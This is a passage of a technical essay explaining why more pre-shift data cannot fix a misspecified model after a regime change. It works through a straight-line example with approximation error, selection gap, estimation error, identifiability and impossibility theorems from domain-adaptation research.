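# Why more data cannot fix a model whose hypothesis class lacks a term that a regime change brings in

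## Which parts of a model's error can more data remove after a regime change?

Supervised learning takes pairs of inputs x and outcomes y and picks, from a set of functions chosen beforehand, called the hypothesis class, the one that best predicts the outcomes. The class might contain all straight lines, or every function that a neural network of a given design can compute under some setting of its weights. The data determine which function in the class the procedure picks, but no amount of data can make it pick one outside the class.

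This limit can be harmless for a long time and then matter a great deal. Under light loads, a steel spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it, so a straight line fits the measurements of an engineer who has hung only light weights. Under heavy loads, the metal begins to yield and the spring stretches further than the line predicts. The engineer's measurements could not reveal the missing term for yielding because it was zero at every load tested.

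A regime is a range of conditions under which the same relations between inputs and outcomes are active, and the change from light to heavy loads is a regime change. Pre-shift data are observations from before the change, and post-shift data are observations from after it (learning theory calls them source and target data). The yielding term is a missing component because no straight line can express it and it matters once the loads are heavy. More light-load measurements would determine the straight line more precisely. The error under heavy loads has more than one source, and how much the extra measurements reduce it depends on those sources.

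### Risk, noise and the usual split

*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines the risk of a function as its expected loss over the distribution that generates inputs and outcomes, and the empirical risk as its average loss over a finite sample. From here on, the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome. The same input can give different outcomes, and even someone who knew the true relation could predict only their average. The variance of the outcomes around that average is called noise, and it is part of the risk.

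The standard way to divide the remaining error dates back to work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s and is explained in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024). Approximation error is the risk beyond noise of the best function in the class, meaning the one with the lowest risk on the true distribution. A procedure with finitely many samples usually selects a different function, and the additional risk of that function is the estimation error. Estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, but approximation error does not depend on the sample. Enlarging the class tends to lower approximation error and raise estimation error, because the same data must be used to choose among more functions. Brown and Ali also include an optimisation error, for procedures that fail to find the function with the lowest empirical risk. Fitting a straight line by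 least squares finds that function exactly, so the optimisation error is zero in the example below.

A class that contains the true relation is well-specified and has no approximation error. A class that does not contain it is misspecified.

All of this assumes one distribution. A regime change brings in a second, so the best function in the class has to be defined separately for the old distribution and the new one. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) defines the two functions as the minimisers of mean squared error on the training data and on the test data. They coincide when the class is well specified, so a fit to old data also converges on the right answer for new data, but they may differ when the class is misspecified. More old data then move the fit towards a function that may suit the new inputs badly.

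Whether a class is well-specified therefore depends on both sets of inputs. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) defines a linear model as correctly specified only if it matches the true relation on both the source and the target inputs. A class can pass every check on past inputs and still be misspecified, because the mismatch can lie entirely in inputs that have not occurred yet.

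### Two descriptions of one change

Textbooks classify distribution shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the distribution of the outcome given the input does not. In concept shift, the distribution of the outcome given the input changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. Its example of concept shift is the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States.

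A component that is zero on all past inputs fits both descriptions. Suppose the truth is

y = 2x + 3·max(0, x−1)² + noise,

with inputs between 0 and 1 before the change and between 1 and 3 after it. The curved term is zero up to x = 1. One analyst writes down this single relation, holds that it was always in force, and concludes that only the inputs moved. That is covariate shift. Another holds that the relation used to be y = 2x everywhere and later acquired a curved term, which is concept shift. The two accounts imply exactly the same old data and exactly the same new data. An old observation with x above 1 could have decided between them, and there is none.

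The formal reason, given by Chen and Xia (2026) in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, is that a distribution determines the conditional distribution of the outcome only where its inputs occur. Elsewhere, any conditional distribution is consistent with it. Earlier theory measured concept shift as the absolute difference between the old relation and the new one, averaged over the new inputs. When the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones, this average has no definite value because it depends on how the analyst extends the old relation. In the example, it is 4 if the analyst extends the relation as 2x and 0 if the analyst extends it along the curve.

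Chen and Xia fix the definition with optimal transport, which moves one distribution of inputs onto another with the least total movement. Their measure pairs old inputs with new ones according to that transport plan and compares the distributions of outcomes within each pair, which gives a unique number even if the two input ranges do not overlap. In the example, that number is 7. It would still be 3 if y = 2x held throughout, because the measure compares outcomes at different inputs and the line rises between them. Chen and Xia use the measure to bound errors, but it does not isolate the new component.

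*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) handles the same obstacle with a convention. Its method divides a drop in performance among causes. In one example, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia is 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method compares the relation between inputs and outcomes only on inputs that both distributions share. It attributes any loss on inputs that were rare or absent in training to a shift in inputs, so it would classify a yielding spring as a case of covariate shift.

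Whether a change counts as concept shift can also depend on which variables were recorded. Cai and colleagues list changes in the distribution of unrecorded factors as one cause of concept shift, and one remedy they propose is to look for additional inputs that make the relation between inputs and outcome stable again. An engineer who records the load on a spring sees new input values after the change, while a colleague who records only the date and temperature for the same spring sees familiar inputs give unfamiliar outcomes.

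"Irreducible error" also has several meanings. It usually means the noise. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (2023) applies it to the error from the most recent shift, because that shift affects all the procedures being compared equally. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) applies it to features that a model cannot learn by conventional training, and also to features that are missing because the sample is too small, which more data would supply. For a regime change, it is useful to restrict the term to error that no amount of pre-shift data can reduce. Pre-shift data have the same distribution whatever form the missing component takes, so no learner can recover the component from them. This error may still disappear quickly once post-shift data come in.

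### The straight-line example in full

The relation above is simple enough that we can calculate the model's error exactly. Suppose the noise has variance 1, the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] before the change and on [1, 3] after it, and the hypothesis class consists of all straight lines a + bx. We fit a line by least squares to n observations from before the change, then use it to predict in the new regime.

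Before the change the best line is 2x. It is the true relation on those inputs, so its approximation error there is zero.

Finding the best line after the change takes a little algebra. Write t = x − 2, which runs uniformly from −1 to 1 and has mean 0, mean square 1/3 and mean fourth power 1/5. The curved term becomes

3(x−1)² = 3(t+1)² = 3t² + 6t + 3.

A straight line can reproduce 6t + 3 exactly, but its best approximation to 3t² is the constant 1, the average of 3t². The best linear approximation to the curved term is therefore 6t + 4, and adding 2x gives the line 8x − 8. This line leaves a residual of 3t² − 1, so the approximation error after the change is the mean square of that residual, 9/5 − 2 + 1 = 0.8. No straight line does better on the new inputs, regardless of how many observations, or what kind, are used to fit it.

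A procedure with unlimited pre-shift data, however, returns 2x rather than 8x − 8. The two lines differ by 6x − 8, or 6t + 4, and the mean square of this difference over the new inputs is 36/3 + 16 = 28. We can call this extra error the selection gap, because it comes from selecting the function on the wrong inputs. It adds to the approximation error without any cross term, because the remainder 3t² − 1 averages to zero against every straight line. A direct calculation confirms the total, since the line 2x misses the truth by 3(x−1)², and the mean of 9(x−1)⁴ over [1, 3] is 28.8.

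At x = 3, the true value is 18, the old line predicts 6, and the best new line, 8x − 8, predicts 16. At x = 2, the true value is 7, the old line predicts 4, and the new line predicts 8. At x = 1, the old line correctly predicts 2, while the new line predicts 0. The new line is less accurate than the old one at the near edge of the new regime but more accurate further out, and pre-shift data give no reason to make that tradeoff.

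There remains the effect of the finite sample. A least-squares line from n observations on [0, 1] misses 2x by chance, and for large n the variance of the miss at input x is

(1/n)·(1 + 12(x − ½)²),

where ½ is the mean of the old inputs and 12 is one over their variance. An error in the slope does little harm near the old data and a good deal of harm further away, as with a plank on a pivot. The average of (x − ½)² over the old inputs is 1/12, which gives an estimation error of 2/n before the change. Over the new inputs the average is 31/12, and the estimation error comes to 32/n.

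*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result behind these figures. It shows that, for a well-specified class, the error of a fit to source data alone scales as Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, where I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices before and after the shift. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain the coefficients remain after fitting, and I_T measures how much errors in them increase the loss under the new inputs. For straight lines on these two intervals the trace is 32, and without a shift it is 2. The paper also proves that no other procedure improves on this rate by more than a constant factor. The theorem covers the estimation error in the example, which is the same as it would be if y = 2x held everywhere. It does not cover the remaining error,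 which would be zero in that case.

In general form the three parts are a chain of differences. Write h_T for the best function in the class after the shift, h_S for the best one before it, ĥ for the one that the sample yields, and R for post-shift risk:

R(ĥ) − noise = [R(h_T) − noise] + [R(h_S) − R(h_T)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h_S)].

The bracketed terms are, in order, the approximation error, the selection gap and the estimation error. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any hypothesis class and any loss.

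| Post-shift squared error beyond noise | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Selection gap | 28.00 | 28.00 |
| Estimation error | 0.32 | 0.003 |
| Total | 29.12 | 28.803 |

A hundred times as much data lowers the total by about 1%. Infinitely many further pre-shift observations would take off another 0.003.

These figures are averages over all possible samples. With n = 100, the error of a single fitted line has a mean of 29.12 and a standard deviation of about 5.6, because chance tilts some lines upwards, which brings them nearer the curve. With n = 10,000, the standard deviation is about a tenth of that. Extra pre-shift data therefore make the fitted line vary less from sample to sample, but the line it converges to still has an error of 28.8.

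These proportions are specific to this curve. It bends gently, so a straight line can fit it fairly well, and nearly all of the error is selection gap. If 3·sin(20πx) replaces the curved term for x above 1, nearly all of the error is approximation error instead. No straight line can follow ten oscillations per unit of x, so the approximation error is about 4.5. The best line after the change is still close to 2x, so the selection gap is below 0.01. The identity alone does not determine which part dominates in a real case.

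### What removes each part

Pre-shift data can remove only estimation error. In the example, this error shrinks as 32/n, which is sixteen times the estimation error in the old regime for the same n.

Post-shift data remove the selection gap, and in the example a small number of observations is enough. A line fitted by least squares to 100 observations from [1, 3] has an expected error of about 0.84 beyond noise, of which 0.8 is the minimum for any line and 0.04 comes from the small sample. A line fitted only to old observations, however many, has more than thirty times as much error.

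The procedure does not simply pool the old and new observations, because the old ones would pull the fit back towards a line that suits inputs which no longer occur. Least squares on 10,000 pre-shift and 100 post-shift observations together gives a line with a slope of about 2.7, since the old points outnumber the new by a hundred to one, and its post-shift error is about 18. The extra points would have helped if the model class were well specified.

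The post-shift data must include outcomes. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) separates problems that source data can solve, problems that also need unlabelled target data, and problems in which only labelled target data can show which of several candidate rules is right. The straight-line example belongs to the last group, because new inputs between 1 and 3 show that the regime has changed but not which way the curve bends. New inputs without outcomes can help when the two regimes overlap, because a procedure can then give more weight to old observations that resemble the new ones. Zhang and colleagues show that least squares converges on the best linear fit for the target when each old observation is weighted by the density ratio, which is how many times more often its input occurs after the shift than before. *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that this ratio is infinite wherever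 an input occurs now but never occurred before. This is true of the whole new regime in the example, so there are no old observations to reweight. What happens to the error under partial overlap is a separate problem.

Removing approximation error requires both a richer class and post-shift data. If the class contains every function a + bx + c·max(0, x−1)², it includes the true function, and 100 post-shift observations reduce the expected error to about 0.03. Straight lines stay at 0.8 even with unlimited post-shift data. Fitting the richer class to unlimited pre-shift data leaves c undetermined, because the term that c multiplies is zero for every observation, so least squares fits equally well with c = 3, c = 0 or c = −50. A procedure that returns c = 3 from such data does so because of a prior assumption or luck.

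When a model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training, Cai and colleagues give the common advice to collect such examples and then retrain or fine-tune. Retraining within the same class closes the selection gap, which is 28.0 of the 28.8 in the example, but leaves the other 0.8. With the oscillating component, the same data collection would achieve almost nothing, and the engineers might well conclude that they had not collected enough.

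### Why the names and the test scores mislead

Many writers use "approximation error" or a near synonym for the approximation error and the selection gap together, which makes some sense because neither shrinks as pre-shift data accumulate. In *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) bound the post-shift error of a least-squares fit by a statistical term that falls as 1/n and a misspecification term that covers everything that remains with infinite pre-shift data. They assume a bounded density ratio, which the straight-line example violates, but grouping that example's approximation error and selection gap in the same way would give 28.8.

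Analyzing the error as bias and variance leads to the same conclusion. Brown and Ali show that for ordinary least squares under a single distribution, bias equals approximation error and variance equals estimation error. They warn that these equalities fail for most other methods. The equalities also fail for least squares once the inputs shift. The fitted line's bias after the shift is 28.8, although the class contains a line whose error is 0.8.

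Other definitions of approximation error give different values. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) defines approximation bias by how well the model class can match the source distribution, which gives zero for straight lines on [0, 1]. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David defines approximation error as the lowest risk in the class, including noise, which is 1.8 after the change. Depending on the definition, the approximation error in this example can therefore be 0, 0.8, 1.8 or 28.8.

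The 28.8 figure is the most harmful in practice, because a team told that its model has an approximation error of that size will naturally look for a more flexible model. There is no reason to expect that model to do better without post-shift data, and with 100 post-shift observations the straight line would already do nearly as well as the team could want.

Measuring a model's error on data held out from training does not show how well it will predict after a regime change if the held-out data come from the old regime. Zhang and colleagues state that the average squared error over source observations is an unbiased estimate of the source risk but, in general, not of the target risk. In the straight-line example, the expected held-out error is the noise plus the pre-shift estimation error, 1 + 2/n. It falls from 1.02 with 100 training observations to 1.0002 with 10,000, so the model appears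 to be approaching the truth. The corresponding errors after the change, including noise, are 30.12 and 29.80. Apart from noise, the held-out error includes only the estimation error, at a sixteenth of its post-shift size, and omits the selection gap and the approximation error. A larger test set from the old regime would estimate the 1.02 more precisely, but it would not help choose between the line 2x and the true curved relation, because they make identical predictions on inputs between 0 and 1.

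## Why do data from before the change say nothing about the missing component?

An analyst who suspects a curved term can enlarge the class to all functions a + bx + c·max(0, x−1)², but observations from before the change still leave c undetermined. The algebra of least squares and the likelihood both show why. Comparing two possible worlds then shows that no learning procedure can determine c from those observations.

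### Adding the missing column

Least squares works on a table with one row per observation and one column per coefficient. Here the columns hold 1, x and max(0, x−1)². Old observations at x = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 give the rows

(1, 0.2, 0), (1, 0.5, 0), (1, 0.9, 0).

No old input exceeds 1, so the last entry is zero in every row, however many rows there are. The fitted value is a + bx + c·0, so c drops out of the sum of squared errors and every value of c fits equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Pre-shift data identify a and b but not c.

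Software will usually return a number for c anyway, and that number depends on how the software chooses among coefficients that fit equally well. A minimum-norm fit picks those with the smallest sum of squares. A nonzero c would add to that sum without improving the fit, so c is set to zero. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, also sets c to zero. Gradient descent adjusts each coefficient from its initial value in whichever direction reduces the error. Changing c does not reduce the error, so c keeps its initial value. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) notes the same behaviour in neural networks, where a weight that multiplies an always-zero input keeps its initial value unless there is an explicit penalty.

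If a and b are correct and the procedure returns ĉ for c, the prediction is off by (ĉ − 3)(x−1)². The mean of (x−1)⁴ over the new inputs is 3.2, so the post-shift error is 3.2(ĉ − 3)². For ĉ = 0 this is 28.8, the same as the old straight line's error. If gradient descent starts c at a random value with mean 0 and variance 1, the error averages 32. Adding the correct term has therefore not yet helped the analyst. The 0.8 that used to be approximation error is now part of the selection gap.

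The minimum-norm answer also depends on how the analyst writes the new term. Someone who expects a kink at x = 1 might instead add the column |x − 1|, with coefficient d. On the old inputs this column equals 1 − x, which the columns for a and b can already reproduce, so old data determine only a + d and b − d. The old relation requires a + d = 0 and b − d = 2, and the minimum-norm solution is a = 2/3, b = 4/3 and d = −2/3. The fitted function follows 2x up to x = 1 and then continues with a slope of 2/3, although the old data contain no bend. At x = 3 it predicts 3.3, while the line 2x predicts 6 and the true value is 18. Its error over the new regime is about 47.

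### The likelihood and the posterior

The likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes, seen as a function of the unknown coefficients. For normal noise with variance 1, its logarithm is, up to a constant,

−½ Σ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ − c·max(0, xᵢ−1)²)².

On old inputs the last term vanishes, and the likelihood is perfectly flat in c.

Fisher information measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves, and therefore how precisely the data can locate a coefficient. The entry for c from one observation is the mean of max(0, x−1)⁴, which is 3.2 on the new inputs and 0 on the old ones. A sample of n observations contains n times as much information, and n times zero is zero. For one old observation, the full matrix, in the order a, b, c, is

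| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row of zeros makes the matrix singular, so it has no inverse. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that, under weak regularity conditions, data can distinguish a set of parameter values from all nearby ones exactly when this matrix is nonsingular. Ge and colleagues prove a rate of Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n for well-specified classes, but it also uses the inverse, so it gives no guarantee for the enlarged class, even though that class is well-specified. If the curved term were only weak on the old inputs, its entry would be small but positive.

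Old data contain no information about c by themselves, but they help estimate it once new observations arrive, provided that a and b keep their values through the change. In new data alone, a shift in the intercept and slope can reproduce most of the curved term, so each observation adds only 4/45, or about 0.09, to the information about c. If a large old sample has already fixed a and b, each new observation adds 3.2, or 36 times as much.

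A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over the coefficients and multiplies it by the likelihood to obtain the posterior. If the prior treats c as independent of a and b, the result is

p(a, b, c | data) ∝ [L(a, b) · p(a, b)] · p(c).

The data enter only through the bracket. Integrating over a and b leaves p(c), so the posterior for c equals its prior however many old observations we collect. Izmailov and colleagues prove this as a lemma for neural-network weights whose input is zero throughout training. They extend it to any case where the training inputs all satisfy the same linear equation. The old observations above are such a case, because x + |x−1| = 1 for every one of them.

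Izmailov and colleagues also tested the result on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images in which many pixels near the border are black in every training image. They sampled small networks from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that approximates the posterior closely. Along directions in which the training images barely vary, the spread of the sampled weights almost exactly matched the prior. Ordinary training, which looks for the single most probable set of weights, left the corresponding weights close to zero. When they added noise to the test images along these directions, the conventionally trained network remained accurate, while the Bayesian average of networks got much worse. On heavily pixelated photographs from another collection, a larger Bayesian network classified 44% correctly and a conventional one 69%, although the Bayesian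 network did better on clean photographs.

Zero was a good value for those weights because the added noise had no bearing on which digit an image showed, but it is the wrong value for the yielding spring. Nothing in either training set distinguishes the two cases, so the conventional network was robust because its default happened to suit the test.

Izmailov and colleagues point out that in models that are linear in their coefficients, the Bayesian average and the most probable setting give the same mean prediction. With a prior for c centred on 0, both predict 2x, but the Bayesian prediction also has a spread. If the prior standard deviation of c is 3, uncertainty about c alone gives the prediction at x = 3 a standard deviation of 12, and no amount of old data reduces it.

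#### When the prior links the coefficients

An engineer may believe that springs which stretch more under light loads also yield more sharply. Then c is not independent of b in the engineer's prior, so old data can shift the distribution of c. Florens and Simoni (2021) explain how in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*. For fixed values of the identified parameters, data never change the distribution of the unidentified ones. But data do change the distribution of the identified parameters, and if the prior links the two kinds of parameter, the distribution of the unidentified ones can change as a result.

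For example, suppose the engineer has a joint normal prior in which b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, c has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and the correlation between them is 0.6. Unlimited old data fix b at 2, one standard deviation above its prior mean. This raises the expected value of c to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and lowers its standard deviation from 3 to 2.4. The post-shift error of the mean prediction falls from 28.8 to 4.6. A colleague who believes the correlation is −0.6 sees the same data, revises c to −1.8, and ends up with an error of 73.7. Both learn from the data that b = 2, but they infer c from b using their priors, and nothing in the old data favours one prior correlation over the other.

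Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, sums this up as "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to one) always makes the analysis possible, but some quantities then have identical priors and posteriors. For the first engineer, one such quantity is c − 1.8b, whose standard deviation stays at 2.4 however many old observations are added.

Statisticians have argued over how much unidentifiability matters. *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) reviews the debate, starting from Dennis Lindley's 1971 remark that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Joseph Kadane held that identification is a property of the likelihood and is therefore the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians. The example fits both statements. The posterior for c is a valid distribution that a decision-maker can use, but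 the data were informative only about a and b. San Martín and González would call a and b together the minimal sufficient parameter, the smallest description of how the observed data arise.

A strict enough link between b and c does identify c. If the engineer knew that c = 1.5b for every spring, old data would give b = 2 and hence c = 3. Florens and Simoni regard identification of this kind in parametric models as artificial, because it comes entirely from the prior. That seems right when an analyst chooses the link for convenience. A link that rests on a physical law is real knowledge, but it comes from outside the old data, which the model would fit just as well if the law were false.

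### Two worlds with the same past

An argument that statisticians associate with Lucien Le Cam rules out correct extrapolation by any procedure, however clever.

Let the truth be f₊(x) = 2x + 3·max(0, x−1)² in one world and f₋(x) = 2x − 3·max(0, x−1)² in the other. Both functions equal 2x on the old inputs, so a sample of n old observations has exactly the same distribution in both worlds. Any procedure, even one that uses random numbers, therefore returns its prediction function ĥ with the same probabilities in both. At any new input x, the squared errors of ĥ in the two worlds satisfy

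(ĥ − f₊)² + (ĥ − f₋)² = 2(ĥ − 2x)² + 2·9(x−1)⁴.

The mean of 9(x−1)⁴ over the new inputs is 28.8, and the other term on the right cannot be negative. The two post-shift errors therefore add up to at least 57.6, so at least one of them is 28.8 or more, regardless of the sample size.

The line 2x has an error of 28.8 in each world, which attains this bound, so the naive fit is the best available procedure by this standard. A procedure that predicts the upward curve has no error if that curve is correct and an error of 115.2 if it is not.

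With only old data, however much, one can do no better than chance at identifying the right world. New inputs without outcomes do not help, because they have the same distribution in both worlds, but a single new outcome helps a great deal. At x = 3, the expected outcome is 18 in one world and −6 in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 1. If old data have fixed the line 2x, one labelled observation at a randomly chosen new input is enough to identify the right world about 88% of the time, even though the two expected outcomes may be close together at that input.

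The figure of 28.8 depends on the choice of ±3. For coefficients of ±K, the same steps give 3.2K², so an analyst who cannot bound the size of the missing component has no finite guarantee.

### The impossibility theorems of 2010

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) applies the same reasoning to classification in general. A procedure receives m labelled observations from the source and n unlabelled inputs from the target, and must assign each target input one of two labels. Practitioners often justify such transfers by assuming covariate shift, which means that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. They may also assume that the two input distributions are close, as judged by the sets on which functions in the class disagree, or that the class contains a jointly good hypothesis, meaning one function with low error on both source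 and target.

Earlier work had shown that learning is possible when the source and target inputs are close and a single hypothesis does well on both. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. One of their theorems covers covariate shift with a jointly good hypothesis, for simple classes such as thresholds on a line. For every ε > 0, there are source and target distributions such that, for any learning procedure and any number of source and target examples, some labelling makes the procedure mislabel at least half of the target with probability at least 1/2. That labelling respects covariate shift, and some function in the class has source and target errors that add up to at most ε. They prove the same result for covariate shift with close inputs in a companion theorem.

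The enlarged class in the running example is in much the same position. It contains a function that is right in both regimes, and if we take a single relation to have always held, covariate shift holds too. Old data and new inputs still do not determine c. The class of straight lines does not even contain a function that does well in both regimes, since the best compromise line's errors in the two regimes sum to about 4.6 beyond noise.

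The proof builds on a pair of examples that also show what reweighting can do. The hypothesis class consists of thresholds, which assign label 1 below a cut-off and label 0 above it. Suppose the source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the source labels are 1 up to 0.7, 0 from there to 0.9, and 1 again from 0.9 onwards. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold for the source cuts at 0.7 and mislabels a tenth of the source. A procedure that reweights the source to resemble the target looks only at the last stretch and gives label 1 to everything there. The errors on the target then depend on labels that the procedure never receives:

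| True target labels | Error of plain fit | Error of reweighted fit |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

Both rows have the same source observations and target inputs as training data. An analyst who has only these data cannot tell whether reweighting will fix the model or make it much worse.

The row with labels of 0 violates covariate shift because source inputs between 0.9 and 1 have label 1. Ben-David and colleagues fix this in the proof by placing source and target inputs on alternating points of a fine grid, so that no input occurs in both. Covariate shift then holds whatever the target labels are. The errors of any prediction under the two labellings add up to 100%, so the two-world argument applies. Ben-David and colleagues observe that real samples resemble this grid. When there are far more possible inputs than observations, the same input rarely appears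 in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes stronger assumptions: covariate shift, a close relationship between source and target, and a small class that contains a perfect rule for the target. Even so, the total number of observations needed in the worst case grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. The paper also describes settings in which most of those observations can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to obtain, while the labelled source sample can stay at its usual size.

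### A lower bound for training on calm periods

In many applications, the new regime is not certain to arrive. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, a preprint by an independent researcher, models a world that switches at random between calm and crisis. Let p be the probability that a calm period gives way to a crisis at the next step, and π the share of crisis observations in the training data. Future risk and training risk are both weighted averages of a model's risk in calm and in crisis, so for any model

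future risk − training risk = (p − π)(crisis risk − calm risk).

If the training data in the running example come only from the old regime and the regime changes with probability 0.1, the expected error is 0.1 times the worst-case error of 28.8, or 2.88.

Poudel's main negative result is that when training uses calm periods alone (π = 0), every procedure has a worst-case expected excess risk of at least p·D, whatever the sample size. D measures how well the class can tell the regimes apart. It is the largest difference between crisis and calm in how often two functions in the class disagree.

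The proof in the appendix compares two worlds that give opposite labels to one particular input, which never occurs in calm periods and occurs with probability q in a crisis. Calm data are the same in both worlds, so the best a procedure can do at this input is guess at random. It is then wrong half the time in either world, and its excess risk is p·q/2.

This is half of what the theorem states. Two functions that disagree only at the special input do so with probability q in a crisis and never in calm periods, so D = q by Poudel's definition. The appendix gets D = q/2 because it halves the difference once too often. With q = 0.4 and p = 0.1, the theorem gives an excess risk of at least 0.04 for every procedure, but a coin toss has an excess risk of only 0.02 in both worlds. The proof therefore supports a bound of p·D/2. Another construction might recover the stated constant, but the appendix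 does not contain one. The correction leaves a factor of two between this lower bound and Poudel's upper bound, which the preprint describes as matching. The more important conclusion, that the bound stays the same however much calm data a procedure has, still holds.

A factor of one half is usual for two-world arguments with binary labels, where a procedure can do no better than guess at random. Under squared error, a procedure can predict the midpoint between f₊ and f₋, and its error in either world is then only a quarter of the mean squared distance between them. In the running example that distance is 115.2, and a quarter of it is 28.8.

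Once the training data include some crises, Poudel's bound on the worst-case excess risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√(π·n_eff), where π is the share of crises. The effective sample size n_eff is smaller than n because successive observations within a long regime are not independent. With n_eff = 1,000, a crisis share of 5% and q = 0.4, the training data would contain about 20 observations of the special input on average. Halving the bound takes four times the effective sample or four times the share of crises. This decline is slower than the example with ±3 might suggest, because in the worst case each label at the special input has a probability close to one half, which makes the possible worlds hard to tell apart. If the labels were certain, one observation there would be enough to distinguish them.

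### Does the result need an adversary?

All of these bounds hold for the worse of two worlds, and real coefficients are not chosen to maximize a forecaster's error. In the running example, however, the worst-case assumption determines only the size of the bound. Suppose instead that c is drawn from a known distribution with variance τ². The best prediction uses the mean of that distribution, and its expected post-shift error is 3.2τ² plus any remaining estimation error in a and b. If c is equally likely to be +3 or −3, the first term is again 28.8. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it is 0.8, which is tolerable for many purposes. Neither figure falls as old data accumulate. Good prior knowledge of c can make this term small, regardless of how many old observations there are.

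*Beyond Discrepancy* extends this objection by arguing that worst-case theory is often too pessimistic, since many large models do well on data that differ considerably from their training data. It assumes instead that the two regimes share a structure, which at least one of a known collection of feature maps captures. A feature map translates raw inputs into some other description. The map that links the regimes keeps everything needed to predict source labels and places every target input close to some source input. Inputs that lie close together under this map have the same best label. If the analyst knows which map this is, source data alone are enough. A nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the most common label among the training inputs closest to it under the map, and its target error approaches the lowest possible as the source sample grows.

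This can work when a pattern repeats. If the truth were sin(2πx) throughout, the map could send each x to its fractional part, and data from 0 to 1 would determine every later cycle. The same idea carried over to regression fails for the running example. Expected outcomes in the old regime never exceed 2, while the expected outcome at x = 3 is 18, so any map that places x = 3 next to an old input groups very different outcomes together. Assuming shared structure helps when the new regime repeats or recombines what the old one contained, which may well describe many of the successes that motivate the objection. By definition, the assumption rules out a component whose effects have no counterpart in the old data.

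Even where a linking map exists, the analyst has to find it. *Beyond Discrepancy* proves that source data suffice if every map that preserves the source labels also links the regimes. If some map preserves the labels without linking the regimes, any procedure that succeeds on the given target fails on some other pair of regimes for which the assumption also holds, and whose source distribution can be arbitrarily close to the original. On that pair, the procedure's error exceeds the minimum by more than 1/4, with probability at least 1/4, at arbitrarily large sample sizes. The analyst can use old data to check whether a map preserves the source labels, but needs new inputs to check that it places them near old ones, and new outcomes to check that neighbours share the same best label.

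## When do data from before the change carry some information after all?

Old data leave c undetermined because the curved term in the running example is exactly zero at every old input. If a term is small at those inputs but not zero, enough observations will reveal it. An analyst can also learn something about a new regime from old data if they already know which terms the true equation may contain, or if the condition that drives the change varied before the change. Each of these exceptions depends on an assumption that the analyst cannot fully check with old data.

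### A component that is faint before the change

Suppose the truth is y = 2x + c·x², the noise has variance 1, and the hypothesis class contains every function a + bx + cx². The squared term affects y at every input above zero, so unlimited old data would determine c. The only error beyond noise is therefore estimation error, which more old data reduce.

How quickly they reduce it depends on how well the data can distinguish x² from a straight line. For inputs uniform on [0, L], the best straight-line approximation to x² is Lx − L²/6. The remainder, x² − Lx + L²/6, has a mean square of L⁴/180. Only this remainder carries information about c, because changes in a and b can imitate the rest. For large n, the variance of the least-squares estimate is therefore

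Var(ĉ) = 180/(n·L⁴).

This variance is 180/n for inputs on [0, 1] and 1,800,000/n for inputs on [0, 0.1], so a standard error of 0.1 requires 18,000 observations in the first case and 180 million in the second. If an engineer can choose the inputs, the best design puts half of them at the midpoint of the range and a quarter at each end, which lowers the 180 to 64. That reduces the number of observations needed by a factor of less than three, while making the range ten times as wide reduces it by a factor of 10,000.

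Statisticians call c weakly identified when the data determine it in principle but leave it very uncertain at realistic sample sizes. Weak identification can lead to worse predictions than no identification. Suppose c = 1, the analyst has 10,000 old observations, and the new inputs are uniform on [1, 3]. The table gives the expected post-shift error beyond noise for two least-squares fits.

| Old inputs | Standard error of ĉ | Error of a + bx + cx² | Error of a + bx |
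|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 9.3 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 13.4 | about 4,000 | 22.8 |

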